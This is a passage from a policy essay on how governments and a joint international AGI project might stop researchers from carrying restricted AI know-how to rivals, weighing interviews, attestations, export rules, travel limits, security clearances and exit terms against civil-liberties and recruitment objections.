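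Interviews are meant to find out whether people with the relevant skills have continued restricted work. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. The draft lets the researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, so someone working on that state's own secret project would have to answer in front of its officials. Skilled questioning has mixed results, since Fuchs eventually confessed but Hall admitted nothing. Scher suggests research into better lie detection, because scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

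Attestations are signed statements that an organisation is doing no restricted research. Scher proposes collecting them from at least five employees in different divisions, so that several people would have to lie to make a false declaration. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law of 2002, similarly makes chief executives certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. Attestations require few resources, but Scher thinks they would not work against a highly competent adversary. Linwei Ding's signed statement satisfied Google's first investigator.

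### Restrictions already in use

Some employers make departing researchers wait before they can help a rival. Futurism's *Salad Days* reports that Google DeepMind gives departing staff paid leave and that British non-compete clauses typically last six months to a year. Such clauses are much harder to enforce in the United States, especially in California. Algorithmic insights lose value quickly, so a year's delay could make much of what a researcher remembers obsolete, but the researcher would still be skilled.

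The United States also restricts what foreign staff may learn. Its law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export, even inside the country, so a company needs an export licence first. Urenco had a comparable rule for citizens of non-member countries, but Khan's employer avoided it by underestimating how much he would see. A rule based on nationality also would not have covered Hall, who was American.

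China has reportedly gone further and limited travel. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources. Travel limits can prevent researchers from openly joining a foreign employer, but researchers can still explain an idea in a message.

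In the United States, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends helping AI companies qualify for government security clearances and designing similar internal systems for companies that do no classified work. This would restrict what employees can learn before they leave. In the Manhattan Project, restricting what people could learn worked better than trying to judge their loyalty.

### Exit terms in a joint project

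*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, includes a draft treaty with no terms for staff who leave, though a joint AI project would need them. The paper proposes that nine founding countries oversee the development of AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. The project would own the intellectual property, which would give it a claim to a stolen file but little claim to a former engineer's judgement about which experiments are worth running.

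The draft would divide access to the model weights among the founding countries. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the whole. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so a thief could not use the encrypted file alone. But the project would have to reassemble the weights to run the model, and the people who trained it would still know how they did it.

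Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes stricter rules for people while they work on a joint project. The project would be a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies, with American agencies in charge of security. High security could mean questions about employees' finances and foreign relatives, approval for conference trips, and work in windowless rooms without personal phones. Belfield also points to the F-35 fighter program, in which a partner's financial contribution affects how much technology it receives. A joint AI project with similar tiers could limit what some members' experts learn.

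MIRI's post comes closest to proposing continued pay. It suggests funded jobs in safer research for former AI developers, which would also make them more expensive for a rival to hire. At an assumed $500,000 per person, these jobs would cost $2.5 billion a year for 5,000 people and $35 billion a year for 70,000, far more than it cost to support the Soviet scientists.

British officials sent contradictory letters to French scientists leaving the wartime Montreal Laboratory. Their case shows why a project should settle the terms for leaving before it hires anyone.

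### Objections and replies

The civil-liberties objection is that governments would monitor people for what they knew, even if they had broken no law. Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian governments could misuse their plan. They reply that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence if there were no treaty. They also propose narrow powers and multilateral oversight, and point out that the United States already restricts nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance. The first reply will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is realistic and that the treaty would prevent it. Existing surveillance shows that governments can monitor people, but not that they would do so fairly.

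American law may also limit these proposals. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, including work outside government, but notes that any such system must conform to the law. Courts have not settled whether the act can constitutionally make privately produced weapons information secret. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

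Strict rules could also drive researchers to rivals. Belfield expects high security to hurt recruitment and retention badly, so companies are unlikely to adopt it unless their competitors must do the same. A treaty would impose the same rules on all its members, but it would make countries outside it more attractive to researchers. MIRI accepts that even a few researchers who moved there could make a large difference. It replies that they would find few chips to work with if the treaty controlled the supply. This argument is convincing for frontier-scale training but less so for small experiments. The most dangerous period may be the months before a treaty takes effect, when researchers know the rules are coming and can still leave legally. Coercion can also backfire, as it did when the United States deported Qian Xuesen and China put him in charge of its missile research.

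Another objection is that secrecy hampers safety research. Training models on human feedback, for example, was partly a safety technique, but it also made the models more useful. A ban on better training methods could cover the next such technique, and cautious researchers might avoid the whole area. Belfield adds that secrecy contributed to Cold War scares such as the supposed "missile gap" by limiting debate about the facts. The MIRI drafters reply that the ban would be narrow and that an international body would clarify its limits, but safety researchers would still have to wait for its rulings.

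*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a formal way for staff inside a closed, purely American project to dissent. Management would have to resolve complaints as well as record them, and a representative could speak for an employee to preserve anonymity. This might also prevent some departures, since disagreement over safety was one reason Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. It would not help outside researchers, who could no longer check the project's work.

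Finally, tracking people becomes less useful as AI does more of the research. Nolan reports that, according to research Anthropic published in June 2026, Claude was already writing the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase. Scher accepts that once AI systems can do the research well enough, a secret project will need compute but no human experts. Scher replies that governments could monitor the AI systems instead, which raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people, and could try to stop models capable of AI research from spreading. But monitoring AI systems works only if inspectors know about the chips they run on.

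The rules for researchers would therefore do the most good if governments adopted them early. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the treaty would become harder to enforce as AI models improved. They also wrote that it was not clear that existing models could make much progress toward superintelligence by themselves, an assumption that is harder to defend in late 2026.

### Would a joint project keep experts or train rivals?

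A joint project could reduce leaks by employing people who would otherwise work for rivals. Under Forethought's plan, members could not train very large models elsewhere without the project's permission, so an expert who left would have few other places to work on them. Forethought also thinks foreign researchers might be more willing to join a shared project than to help the United States dominate AI alone. Theodore Hall's case supports this, since he said he had worried about an American monopoly on the bomb. Sharing the benefits would also give members less reason to start national programs.

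The opposing argument is that a joint project teaches each member's experts things they could not learn at home. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* notes that members of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation its plan draws on, had access to technical information. The paper acknowledges that more participants could make secrets harder to protect. The Manhattan Project trained experts for the British and French national programs.

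Britain's case supports both arguments, because it used those experts to build its own bomb, but only after the United States ended their collaboration. A joint project may therefore reduce leaks while its members stay, but leave them better able to compete if it breaks up. Nobody knows how far Britain would have got without Los Alamos, so the case cannot show which effect is larger.

How much it matters if an AI project breaks up could depend on where its chips are. Forethought would put half of the project's compute in the United States and half in the other founding countries, so a founding country that left might have both trained staff and a data centre on its own soil. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, to guard against a country seizing them. Belfield would keep all the project's clusters in the United States, so an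 ally that left would have experts but none of the project's chips. Allies would also have less protection against being excluded, as Britain was in 1946.

Under either plan, a researcher whose country never joined could still have a motive to take know-how home. Khan came from outside Urenco's three member states, and a Pakistani engineer on a joint AI project that Pakistan had not joined could face the same conflict of loyalties. If the project hired such people, its best protection would be to limit what each of them could see.
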